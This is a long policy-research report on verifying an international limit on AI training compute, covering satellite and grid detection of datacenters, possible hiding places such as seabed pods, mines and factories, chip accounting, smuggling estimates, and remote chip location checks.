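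Radar satellites can take images through cloud and at night. They send out microwaves and measure the echoes, which makes them good at detecting new buildings, disturbed ground and large metal structures. They can't measure heat, and the Federation of American Scientists leaves the question of how useful they are for tracking datacenters to future research.

| Method | What it can show at a datacenter | Main limit |
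| --- | --- | --- |
| Optical satellite | Construction, substations, generators, cooling units | Needs daylight and clear sky |
| Thermal satellite | Which chillers and transformers are running | Coarser images, blocked by cloud |
| Radar satellite | New structures and cleared land, in any weather | Does not measure heat |
| Grid records | Amount and timing of electricity use | Utility has to share them |

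### What can grid records show?

A datacenter runs day and night, so a utility would see a large load that changes little between noon and midnight, whereas an office uses most of its electricity during the day. The load may be below the site's full capacity, because the datacenters on Epoch AI's map typically average 60–80% of theirs once idle time and maintenance are included.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants show the same pattern. Cryptocurrency mines are an even closer match, since they are also buildings full of chips that run continuously. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 such mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each. The largest reach 500 MW. A utility could easily notice a 150 MW customer but would need other evidence to establish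 that the customer was training AI.

Foreign governments also need access to the utility's electricity records. A utility normally shares these with its own government, and a state breaking a treaty would have little reason to pass them on. Some lawful datacenters also generate their own power, which utility meters don't record.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider two further methods and rate neither as a good way to search for datacenters. The traffic between chips during training stays on the cluster's internal network, where an outsider monitoring the internet can't see it. Fans and compressors make noise and shake the ground, but detecting this requires sensors near the building, so vibration is mainly useful for confirming a suspicion.

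### How many datacenters have outsiders found?

Epoch AI's public map is the best test of what outsiders can find with commercial satellite images and open records. The group starts with news reports, company announcements, social media posts and existing databases. It then examines the images and any permits it can find, and estimates each site's power and computing capacity.

In November 2025 the map covered 13 large American datacenters. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, they held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide, a share Epoch AI rounded to 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten apply the 15% to a total of 20.2 million chips, although Epoch AI calculated it from the total of roughly 15 million.

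The figure is now well out of date. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported 44% coverage across 86 sites by September 2026. By December 3, Epoch AI estimated coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The map now has 96 sites with a combined server and network capacity of 15.1 gigawatts.

The half missing from Epoch AI's data may not be hard to find, because Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and has only recently expanded much beyond the United States. But it acknowledges that some datacenters may be too obscure to appear in any source, and that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of compute.

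The map is weaker evidence that outsiders can find a site without a tip. For example, Epoch AI read a news report that Amazon had datacenters in Madison County, Mississippi, which narrowed the search from a country to a county. It then searched images of the county, noticed a large area of cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI also sometimes finds sites by accident. While looking for a Meta datacenter in Ohio, it came across Amazon and Microsoft ones nearby.

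*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) also used images, confirming sites by their standardized building designs and campus layouts, but it started with addresses. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even the largest datacenters from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic.

A government could afford to search for datacenters in satellite images. Commercial images start at roughly $15 per square kilometer, so one set covering all of China would cost about $144 million at that price. Finding enough analysts to examine the images would be harder, so an automatic detector would be valuable.

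### Can a computer find them automatically?

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier that detects whether a satellite image shows a datacenter. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every datacenter above 10 MW in its test sample. It missed four sites, with capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the 0.5 MW sites was a university cluster.

These four missed sites were the only ones in the sample below 10 MW, so the evidence that detection fails at small sizes comes from just four buildings. The largest was 3.2 MW, and the sample included nothing between that and 10 MW, so the classifier's real limit could be anywhere in that range.

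Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of larger sites in the sample, and a perfect score means little without that number. If a classifier finds 20 sites out of 20, for example, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 sites with no misses.

A search also depends on how often the classifier mistakes other buildings for datacenters, and Koopmanschap and Barten report no figure for this either. Suppose a country has a million buildings large enough to check, and the classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand. Analysts would have to investigate 1,000 false alarms, possibly to find a single hidden site. They could rule out many by looking for generators and substations in sharper images. Clymer's result is promising as a first filter, but it doesn't show that a government could search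 a whole country this way.

### How small can a site be before it blends in?

Koopmanschap and Barten examine what datacenters of different sizes would look like, using their round figure of 1 kW per H100-equivalent. They find that smaller sites would have more ordinary cooling equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How common is it elsewhere? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | Large arrays of cooling towers or chillers | Rare outside heavy industry and other datacenters |
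| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual on a building this small |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 | about 100 kW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

The cooling at a datacenter with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because the building is so small. The equipment could fit in about 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field. Among US commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A group of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building is therefore suspicious.

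Cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW, so smaller sites normally use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that sit on a roof or concrete pad and each remove roughly 1 MW of heat. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 100 chillers, and few other buildings have that many. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs one or two, as a hospital does. A whole datacenter with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container with the kind of air conditioner found on many shops.

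Drones and airplanes can take sharper pictures from better angles, which may help with datacenters of around 1,000 H100-equivalents. But the pictures still show only the outside of the building, and a state can refuse to let the aircraft fly over.

Electricity use is also less distinctive at smaller datacenters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 industry survey in which Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 datacenters above 10 MW (a 70% confidence interval). They thought this was probably too low because they lacked data on many company-owned and Chinese sites. Even so, the list is short enough for a determined government to investigate one site at a time. The survey put the number of datacenters above 0.1 MW, the power used by 100 H100-equivalents, at 10,000 to 30,000. Millions of ordinary American businesses also use electricity on that scale.

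Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly with satellites, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on Clymer's analysis alone, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

The amount of compute that fits within a 10 MW limit also depends on the chips. Going by Epoch AI's figures, the servers and network need about 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent at Colossus 2, which uses recent Nvidia chips, and about 2.1 kW at Horinger, which uses Huawei's. A 10 MW site could therefore hold roughly 12,000 H100-equivalents with the Nvidia chips but fewer than 5,000 with Huawei's. A state that had to rely on its own less efficient chips would need a bigger and more visible site for the same work.

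The compute that fits under the limit will also grow, about fourfold in three years if performance per watt keeps improving by a factor of 1.6 a year. A site near the limit of detectability could already complete the example run of 10^26 FLOP in ten months.

All of these results apply to datacenters whose owners made little or no effort to disguise them. Epoch AI usually starts from announcements, news or permits, which a covert project would try to avoid. The Federation of American Scientists studied two well-documented sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten's size estimates assume ordinary buildings with visible, standard cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that a state actively hiding a site might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult.

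## Could a datacenter be hidden underground, underwater or inside a factory?

A state that wanted to hide the example cluster would still have to build, power, cool and repair it. Researchers have considered four kinds of hiding place, each of which makes some of these tasks easier to conceal and others harder.

| Hiding place | Possible giveaways during construction | Possible giveaways during operation |
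| --- | --- | --- |
| Seabed | Shipyard work, cable-laying ships, crane barges | Repair ships, transformer hum, warm patches in calm water |
| Mine or cavern | Excavated rock, new entrances, vibration from digging | Power lines, warm air or water leaving the site, vibration |
| Industrial building | New cooling equipment and electrical work | Cooling units, unusual power use, changes in freight |
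| Orbit | Rocket launches | Satellites that outsiders can track |

### What would an underwater datacenter need?

A few small underwater datacenters already exist. Microsoft's Project Natick left 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, in a sealed steel cylinder that used seawater for cooling. The Chinese company Highlander runs two capsules of about 400 servers each off the island of Hainan and plans to have 100 capsules. An American company, Subsea Cloud, has designed a container filled with a non-conducting liquid at the same pressure as the sea, so the walls can be thinner. However, Teague and colleagues found no independent evidence that Subsea Cloud is operating one.

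Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a leading model underwater. They assumed 100,000 H100-equivalents drawing 150 to 200 MW, split among about 75 to 100 pods of 2 MW each. Each pod would draw about eight times as much power as Natick's 0.24 MW cylinder. With 15 to 30 meters between pods, the cluster would cover 1.7 to 9 hectares.

Teague and colleagues consider power and cooling manageable for an underwater datacenter. Submarine cables routinely carry about a gigawatt, and cold seawater replaces chillers and cooling towers. The network is harder to build. Even at the closest spacing, a square grid of 100 pods would be 135 meters across, too far for the 50-meter optical links common on land. They think a determined state could solve this at a high cost.

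Their upper figure of 200 MW allows for newer chips, but these need less electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* (2026) estimates 42 MW of server and network power for 51,000 H100-equivalents, or about 82 MW per 100,000. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) projects 92 MW for 265,000 by the end of the year, or about 35 MW per 100,000. At the Narvik rate, fewer than 20 pods could hold the cluster. A state limited to Huawei's chips would still need about 210 MW, based on the Horinger site.

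### Why is repair the main obstacle?

Technicians fix many of the faults in a large training run by hand. They reseat the parts that connect optical cables, clean dust off the fibers, and replace failed chips. If the datacenter were in an underwater pod, a ship would have to lift the pod to the surface before they could do any of this.

Teague and colleagues use the interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run to show how often this would matter:

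**16,384 chips × 54 days ÷ 419 interruptions ≈ 2,100 chip-days per interruption**

At the same rate, a training run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted every half hour. Over a month, each pod would have 14 to 19 interruptions. Subsea Cloud says it can retrieve a pod in 4 to 16 hours, but nobody has demonstrated this at scale.

Natick's record looks much better. Fewer than 1% of its servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft credited the dry nitrogen inside the cylinder, which prevents corrosion, and the lack of people to knock cables loose. But Natick contained no AI chips, and when a server failed, the others could take over its work. In a training run, the chips depend on each other's results, so one fault can stop the whole cluster. Nitrogen also doesn't make optical connections more reliable. Microsoft ended the project in 2024, and many observers blamed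 the difficulty of servicing and upgrading sealed hardware.

A state could instead install spare chips and abandon whatever failed. If every interruption permanently disabled a server with eight chips, the cluster would lose about 11% of its chips in a month and three quarters in a year. That assumption is pessimistic, because restarting the software clears many faults. Network faults could cut off more than one server at a time, so the project would also need spare network links. The lack of repairs is still a much smaller problem for a single short run than for a project that has to keep training for years.

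### Would the heat show at the surface?

The pods would warm the sea around them, and a satellite might detect the warmer water. Teague and colleagues calculate how fast the current would have to be to hide the heat. Sea-surface temperature naturally varies by about 0.3 to 0.5°C in the steadier ocean basins, so they assume that a site could warm the surface by 0.3°C without standing out.

Warming a cubic meter of seawater by 1°C takes about 4 million joules, so warming it by 0.3°C takes 1.2 million. A 200 MW cluster gives off 200 million joules a second:

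**200 million ÷ 1.2 million ≈ 167 cubic meters of water per second**

They assume that the current crosses a cluster 100 meters wide and that the heat mixes through the top 10 meters of water. The water therefore passes through an area of 1,000 square meters:

**167 cubic meters per second ÷ 1,000 square meters ≈ 0.17 meters per second**

Coastal currents are usually well above this speed, so a satellite would probably miss the site. Pods are easiest to build and service in calm water, such as a lake or sheltered inlet, but their heat is also easiest to detect there. If the water moved at 0.005 meters per second, a 150 MW cluster spread over a width of 300 meters would warm it by about 0.7°C, assuming the heat mixed through 35 meters of depth. In summer, when warm surface water can limit mixing to 10 meters, the rise would be about 2.4°C.

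The 0.3°C limit may overstate how much warming a cheater could hide. A datacenter stays in one place for months, so an analyst could average many images and look for a patch consistently warmer than the water around it. Averaging 25 independent images would cut random variation to a fifth. However, tides would move the warm patch, and the public Landsat 8 satellite's thermal images don't show details smaller than about 100 meters. SatVu's images are sharper, but its camera lacks the infrared bands that scientists use to correct sea temperatures for moisture in the air.

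### How could monitors find an underwater site?

Other governments could listen for an underwater datacenter, because the transformers in its pods would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that all the pods together would be quieter than a single offshore wind turbine. A floating sensor could detect them from roughly 5 to 20 km away, so it would usually have to be inside the host country's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast. The US Navy's long-range listening network is little help, because it relies on sound traveling through deep water.

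Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make a similar hum, so monitors would still have to confirm the source of what they heard. A small robotic submarine could map the seabed with sonar, but the host might detect it. Teague and colleagues conclude that a treaty would have to explicitly permit such searches.

The best time to find the site is while the state is building it. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of these can lay the large power cables that a cluster would need. Commercial ships carry transponders that broadcast their position, and radar satellites can spot ships that have switched theirs off. Monitors could therefore follow almost every ship that can lay these cables.

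Teague and colleagues also recommend watching the 20 to 30 shipyards they assume could make the pods. That number may be too low, because they use submarine building as their guide to who could make the hulls. A pod at 35 meters faces much less pressure than a submarine at its normal depth, and a liquid-filled pod needs even less strength. The cable ships are probably a more reliable clue.

Both methods fail if the state laid its cable before the treaty began or made the work look like an ordinary commercial project. Monitors would then have to wait for repair ships to appear. A state that fears attack has another reason to avoid the seabed, where it can be hard to identify an attacker. Investigators struggled to establish who was responsible for the explosions that damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022.

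Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater cluster is possible but makes sense only for a state that cares more about secrecy than about cost or speed. They expect a cheater to prefer a mine, a cavern or an ordinary industrial building.

### Could a mine or cavern hold one?

Several companies already run large datacenters inside mountains. The Lefdal Mine Datacenter in Norway occupies a former mine, and its operator says building there costs 40 to 50% as much as building above ground, according to Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month*. Its 80 MW power supply would run almost 100,000 H100-equivalents if the chips were as efficient as those at CoreWeave's Norwegian site, ignoring the power needed for cooling.

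Lefdal also put its new transformers in separate halls deep inside the mountain to protect them from intruders and drones, according to Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*. A satellite could still see an above-ground power line reaching the site, but an analyst would have no substation to measure.

A datacenter inside a mountain still has to release its heat outside. Lefdal uses cold water from a nearby fjord, and BeBeez reports that its 12 heat exchangers can remove 90 MW. DLA Piper (2026) describes another mountain datacenter that draws fjord water from a depth of 100 meters. If the water warmed by 10°C, removing the example cluster's 150 MW of heat would take about 3.6 cubic meters of water a second, which could flow through a pipe 1.5 meters wide. If the warm water were released into a strong current at depth, it would be hard to detect with thermal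 satellites, for the same reasons as with underwater pods. A site far from water would have to blow out thousands of cubic meters of air a second through large ventilation openings.

Digging is harder to hide. At Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 2,000 square meters per 10,000 H100-equivalents, a cluster of 100,000 would need 20,000 square meters. With ceilings 6 meters high, workers would have to remove 120,000 cubic meters of rock, or about 12,000 truckloads of 10 cubic meters each. A state could reduce the digging by using an existing mine, or disguise it as mining or civil engineering.

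The Chinese company Tencent has a larger underground site in Guizhou province, with more than 30,000 square meters of tunnels. Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) claims that from a distance it looks no different from natural caves. But the South China Morning Post reported that Tencent bored five entrances into the hillside, each about 15 meters high, and that state television showed them. Tencent was not trying to hide the site, so it is better evidence of what engineers can build than of what monitors would miss.

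Monitors can also use ground sensors. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already have ways to detect underground construction, though these may not distinguish a datacenter from other tunnels. Koopmanschap and Barten consider vibration sensors especially useful once an underground site is running, although damping the machinery could defeat them.

Repairs are much easier underground than at sea because technicians can walk in. An underground site could therefore operate for years, although its staff and deliveries would have to use a limited number of entrances.

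### Could a factory hide one?

A datacenter hidden in an ordinary industrial building needs no cable ships or tunnels. Trucks can deliver the equipment, and workers arriving each day attract little attention. Teague and colleagues consider this the easiest option to build, though once built it may be easier for monitors to find than an underwater site.

One open example, a cluster run by Elon Musk's company xAI in Atlanta, is already above the 10,000 H100-equivalent mark. It has 11,000 H100s and about 1,400 older chips, which together draw about 17 MW, in a building xAI shares with other tenants. Globaia records no significant change to the building after the cluster began operating, and observers can't tell from the shared cooling equipment how much of the heat comes from xAI. Outsiders know about the cluster because a news outlet reported on documents submitted to a local development agency.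 However, the building was already a datacenter, so treaty inspectors would probably have visited it anyway.

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, made a stronger argument that a factory could hide a datacenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024. He said that China has an aluminum plant that uses more than 5 gigawatts, and doubted that outsiders could tell if it stopped making aluminum and started training AI. China could build other plants to replace the lost metal. Others have made the same argument about steelworks, which also have large power supplies.

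Monitors have two largely independent clues to a disguised datacenter: its cooling equipment and its power use. A datacenter disguised as a warehouse may still be noticed because it uses far more electricity than a warehouse should. Power use is less likely to reveal one disguised as a smelter, since smelters normally use a lot of electricity.

Replacing a whole smelter with a datacenter would also stop the trains or ships that carry its materials, which monitors could notice. At about 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, a 5-gigawatt smelter makes around 3 million tonnes of aluminum a year and needs about twice that weight of alumina, its raw material. But the example cluster would need only 3% of the smelter's power, so the plant could keep making metal and the freight would barely change.

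Steelworks are a poorer match for datacenters in their pattern of power use. Electric steel furnaces melt metal in batches, so their power use rises and falls sharply, while a datacenter's is fairly steady. Monitors might notice the difference if they could get detailed grid records.

Cooling is a better objection to hiding a datacenter in either kind of plant. Furnaces and smelting cells run at hundreds of degrees or more and lose much of their heat through hot gas and the building itself. Chips have to stay far cooler, so a converted hall would need chillers, cooling towers or a large flow of water. At factories that already have such equipment, an analyst would have to judge whether there was more of it than the factory needed.

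Jon Y, who runs the semiconductor channel Asianometry and appeared on the same podcast, objected that a giant central project would attract attention and give saboteurs a single target. Dylan Patel thought isolating the cluster from outside networks might prevent sabotage. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, concluded that if a state can hide the building and the power so easily, other governments have to control the chips.

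### Could a hidden site make its own power?

Off-grid power would keep a site out of a utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten say this is relatively straightforward at any scale and may attract less suspicion as more lawful datacenters generate their own electricity.

But generators also leave detectable signs. Diesel engines that are 40% efficient would burn about 900,000 liters of fuel a day to supply 150 MW, or around 30 tanker trucks' worth. Gas turbines need a pipeline and release hot exhaust, and outsiders counted xAI's turbines in Memphis from an airplane. A hydroelectric dam needs no fuel deliveries, but other governments already know where the large ones are.

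Scher and Thiergart suggest nuclear power as another possibility. The United States has at least 100 naval reactors that each produce between tens and the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a reactor large enough for the example cluster can fit inside a ship. They conclude that a state could probably, though not easily, set up hundreds of megawatts in secret for a training run spread over several sites.

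The comparison shows that the reactor could be compact, but not that a state could secretly install one at a datacenter. Few countries can build naval reactors. A reactor also releases roughly two units of waste heat for each unit of electricity, so a 150 MW cluster with its own reactor would have to get rid of about 450 MW of heat instead of 150 MW.

### What about orbit?

Orbit is a poor hiding place because governments and hobbyists track rocket launches and satellites, and publish the orbits. It is also expensive. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from the University of Virginia, cites an estimate of $135.6 billion for a 1-gigawatt orbital datacenter over five years, against $16.6 billion on the ground. Neither figure includes the chips. The estimate assumes 27-kilowatt satellites, and the example cluster would need more than 5,500 of them. A state might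 conceal what the satellites were computing, but it couldn't conceal the launches. Patel doesn't expect AI chips in space to become common this decade.

### How large a site could stay hidden?

The open examples support Koopmanschap and Barten's warning that a state might hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult. The Atlanta cluster is near the bottom of that range, and Lefdal has almost enough power to reach the top with recent chips. Astral Codex Ten's point that giant datacenters are hard to hide seems right for anything larger, at least until more efficient chips shrink them.

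The evidence is still thin. Koopmanschap and Barten say that active concealment has not been investigated enough, and they call their own range very uncertain. Teague and colleagues did detailed calculations for the sea but compared it with mines and factories in a single paragraph, without similar estimates. The AI Futures Project modeled secret AI projects as part of its work on Plan A. Its *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about such projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

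A useful next step would be to give analysts satellite images of a region containing a site like Lefdal or the Atlanta building and see whether they could find it. The owners of those sites made no effort to hide them, so if the analysts failed, that would be strong evidence that a state could hide a similar one.

Baker and colleagues also expect inspectors to struggle with underwater sites and other well-hidden, tightly guarded sites. They put more weight on whistleblowers and suppliers' records, because even the operator of a site that no satellite can see has to buy specialized equipment.

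## Could enough AI chips be kept out of the count?

Analysts can count chips to estimate roughly how many are still unaccounted for. If they instead check every satellite image of a country and find no hidden datacenter, they still can't tell whether one exists.

Many researchers would rather count AI chips than search for the buildings that house them. Chip accounting, which means tracing every AI chip from the factory to its owner and location, is practical because so few companies make the chips and their memory. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if monitors could reliably track new chips, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when a treaty began.

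### How would monitors count chips?

The count starts at the factory, where inspectors record how many wafers go in and how many working processors come out. They also have to check the scrap, because a factory could report working processors as defective and keep them.

Chips can be counted a second time when they are packaged with memory. The memory usually comes from a different company, so if a packaging plant failed to report 100,000 H100s, with five working memory stacks each, the memory makers would have sold 500,000 stacks that nobody could account for. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a similar check on public sales estimates, using memory, packaging and wafers. Such checks are weaker in a country that makes every part itself, because one government could falsify all the records.

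After packaging, the chips often go to a company that assembles servers, and then to the final customer. Each sale and delivery leaves an invoice or shipping record, but it also gives someone a chance to divert the chips. At the datacenter, inspectors can compare the serial numbers of the installed chips with the sales records. The count then comes down to a subtraction:

**missing chips = chips made − chips scrapped − chips in storage or transit − chips seen in place**

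Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a small-scale example of this. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia cataloged about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Investigators can't tell from these counts where the missing chips are, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none were smuggled.

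### How many chips have a known owner?

Nobody has inspected all the world's AI chips. The best public substitute is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which estimates total sales from company revenue, prices and public statements, then divides them among buyers.

Koopmanschap and Barten use its total of 20.2 million "chips", but the unit is H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) indirectly confirms this by listing Google's holdings as about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The unit matters because 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips count as about 250,000 H100-equivalents, so a million missing H100-equivalents could be only 400,000 physical chips.

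| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | about 14.3 million | 71% |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI | about 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | about 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other | 3.36 million | 17% |

The seven American companies own 15.7 million H100-equivalents, or 78% of the total, which leaves about 4.5 million owned by others. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that monitors could probably trace many of these too, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat that number, which is ten times the size of the example cluster, as roughly the limit on how large a hidden cluster could be.

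They don't show how they get from 4.5 million to 1 million, but a rough check supports them. Epoch AI reports that AI projects backed by governments outside the United States, mainly in countries such as Canada, France and the UK, accounted for 15% of Nvidia's datacenter revenue in 2025. Its figures for Oracle imply that Nvidia sold about 6.7 million H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of that year, and 15% of that is about 1 million. Tesla has another 120,000. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 specialist AI cloud companies in the United States and Europe combined, so those 15 probably own fewer than 850,000 between them.

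Together these owners could hold up to about 2 million of the 3.36 million in the "Other" row, or less if the categories overlap. That leaves at least 1.4 million unaccounted for. Some of this is probably smuggled chips, which the figure for Chinese companies excludes.

### Does an unknown owner mean a hidden cluster?

When the owner of some chips is unknown, this usually means only that an outside analyst could not identify the buyer. A small cloud company may advertise its chips to customers and still not appear in Epoch AI's data, which lists only the largest owners separately.

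The count also includes chips that have not yet been installed. Epoch AI generally counts a chip as sold when the chipmaker delivers it, often to a server assembler, and installation can take weeks or months longer. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that growth rate, about 4 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents were sold in the last quarter of 2025. A one-month delay before installation would leave more than a million H100-equivalents in warehouses, trucks and unfinished datacenters at any time.

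Errors in the estimates can be as large as the million H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for. Epoch AI puts Google's custom chips at between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a range of 1.4 million. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which had inflated its "Other" category by around 1 million, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Koopmanschap and Barten probably used the corrected data. Inspectors with access to the chipmakers' records would avoid most of these errors.

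Conversely, chips with a known owner could still be in a hidden cluster, because the data records who bought them but not where they are or what they are used for. A company with 500,000 recorded chips could put 100,000 of them in an undeclared building without changing the public figures. The limit of 1 million therefore applies only if monitors also check that known owners still have their chips in declared facilities.

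The limit is also out of date. If the stock grows 2.5-fold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2026, in line with sales, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents. The same 5% gap would then be about 2.5 million.

### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

The US has controlled exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, and smuggling around those controls is the best evidence of how many chips can disappear from official records.

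Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* adds up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025 and gets about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Megaspeed and Supermicro, make up almost 90% of the computing power. In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors accuse several of the server maker's employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers, about 141,000 H100-equivalents, to a front company that sent them on to China. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth arrived. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court, although one smaller case, involving 1,776 H100s, ended in a plea deal.

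Investigators presumably miss many shipments, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first starts with the known cases, discounts the doubtful ones and scales up the rest for smuggling that nobody detected:

**total smuggled = confirmed smuggling ÷ share detected**

If investigators had confirmed 100,000 smuggled chips and detected 25% of all smuggling, the total would be 400,000. At a detection rate of 10%, it would be 1 million, and at 80%, it would be 125,000. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling. This method gives a median estimate of about 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents.

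The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells, which gives about 700,000. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

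Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at around 140,000 chips, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and calls this an extrapolation from known cases (CNAS 2025). ChinaTalk used that figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI took parts of its gray-market method from CNAS.

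Trade records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. If the missing $3.2 billion of servers had as much computing power per dollar as the Supermicro servers, they would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap could come from ordinary servers or from differences in how the two countries record goods in transit. Even so, the gap suggests that smuggling on the scale of the court cases is real.

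Individual shipping records reveal much less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China over three years, worth $13.4 million in total, or about 0.5% of the value in the Supermicro case alone. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

### Could a government gather smuggled chips into one cluster?

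Much of the known trade is in small lots. Sellers told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 chips, and one described an order of 2,000. Assembling a 100,000-chip cluster 300 chips at a time would take more than 300 orders.

But the largest networks could supply a cluster much faster. If all the servers in the Supermicro case reached one buyer, that buyer would have more computing power than the example cluster. A government could also require companies on its territory to hand over chips they had already smuggled in.

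Enforcement has improved since chip smuggling began. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee described interviews with members of eight smuggling networks, each of which gave evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Smugglers had also deceived inspectors who gave notice of their visits. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said that the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). US authorities have since broken up several large networks, although the Supermicro case shows that a very large diversion can run for months before they stop it.

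The smugglers mainly had to deceive American companies and officials. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so the Chinese government has had little reason to look for them. If China joined a treaty and meant to comply, it could order owners to declare their smuggled chips. If it meant to cheat, it would already have a reserve of chips that no manufacturer's sales records show to be in China.

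### How can a chip's location be checked remotely?

Inspectors may not discover a missing chip until their next visit, but a remote location check could reveal it within days. The usual method relies on the speed of light.

A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the signature shows which chip replied. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the time between question and answer sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

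**maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2**

A chip that replies to a server in 10 milliseconds is within about 1,000 km of it. The chip is usually closer than that, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. The operator can make a chip appear farther away than it is by slowing its reply, but cannot make it appear nearer, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. Measurements from several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

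The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, says location verification can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to show that a chip has moved from Malaysia to Beijing, but not to identify the building it is in.

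The method fails if someone extracts a chip's secret key, because another device could then reply in its place. A more ordinary problem is a chip that never replies, which may be broken, in storage, disconnected for security reasons or in a smuggler's warehouse. A treaty would need a rule that such chips count as missing until an inspector has seen them.

### What have Nvidia and the US government adopted?

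Nvidia's location software was optional when Reuters reported on it in December 2025. According to TechInformed, customers would install it themselves, and it would estimate a chip's location from operating data and the time a signal took to reach Nvidia's servers. The software was available first for Blackwell chips, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. It therefore did not initially cover the older chips involved in many smuggling cases.

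On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The company will also carry out physical checks (Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). Nvidia has not given a start date.

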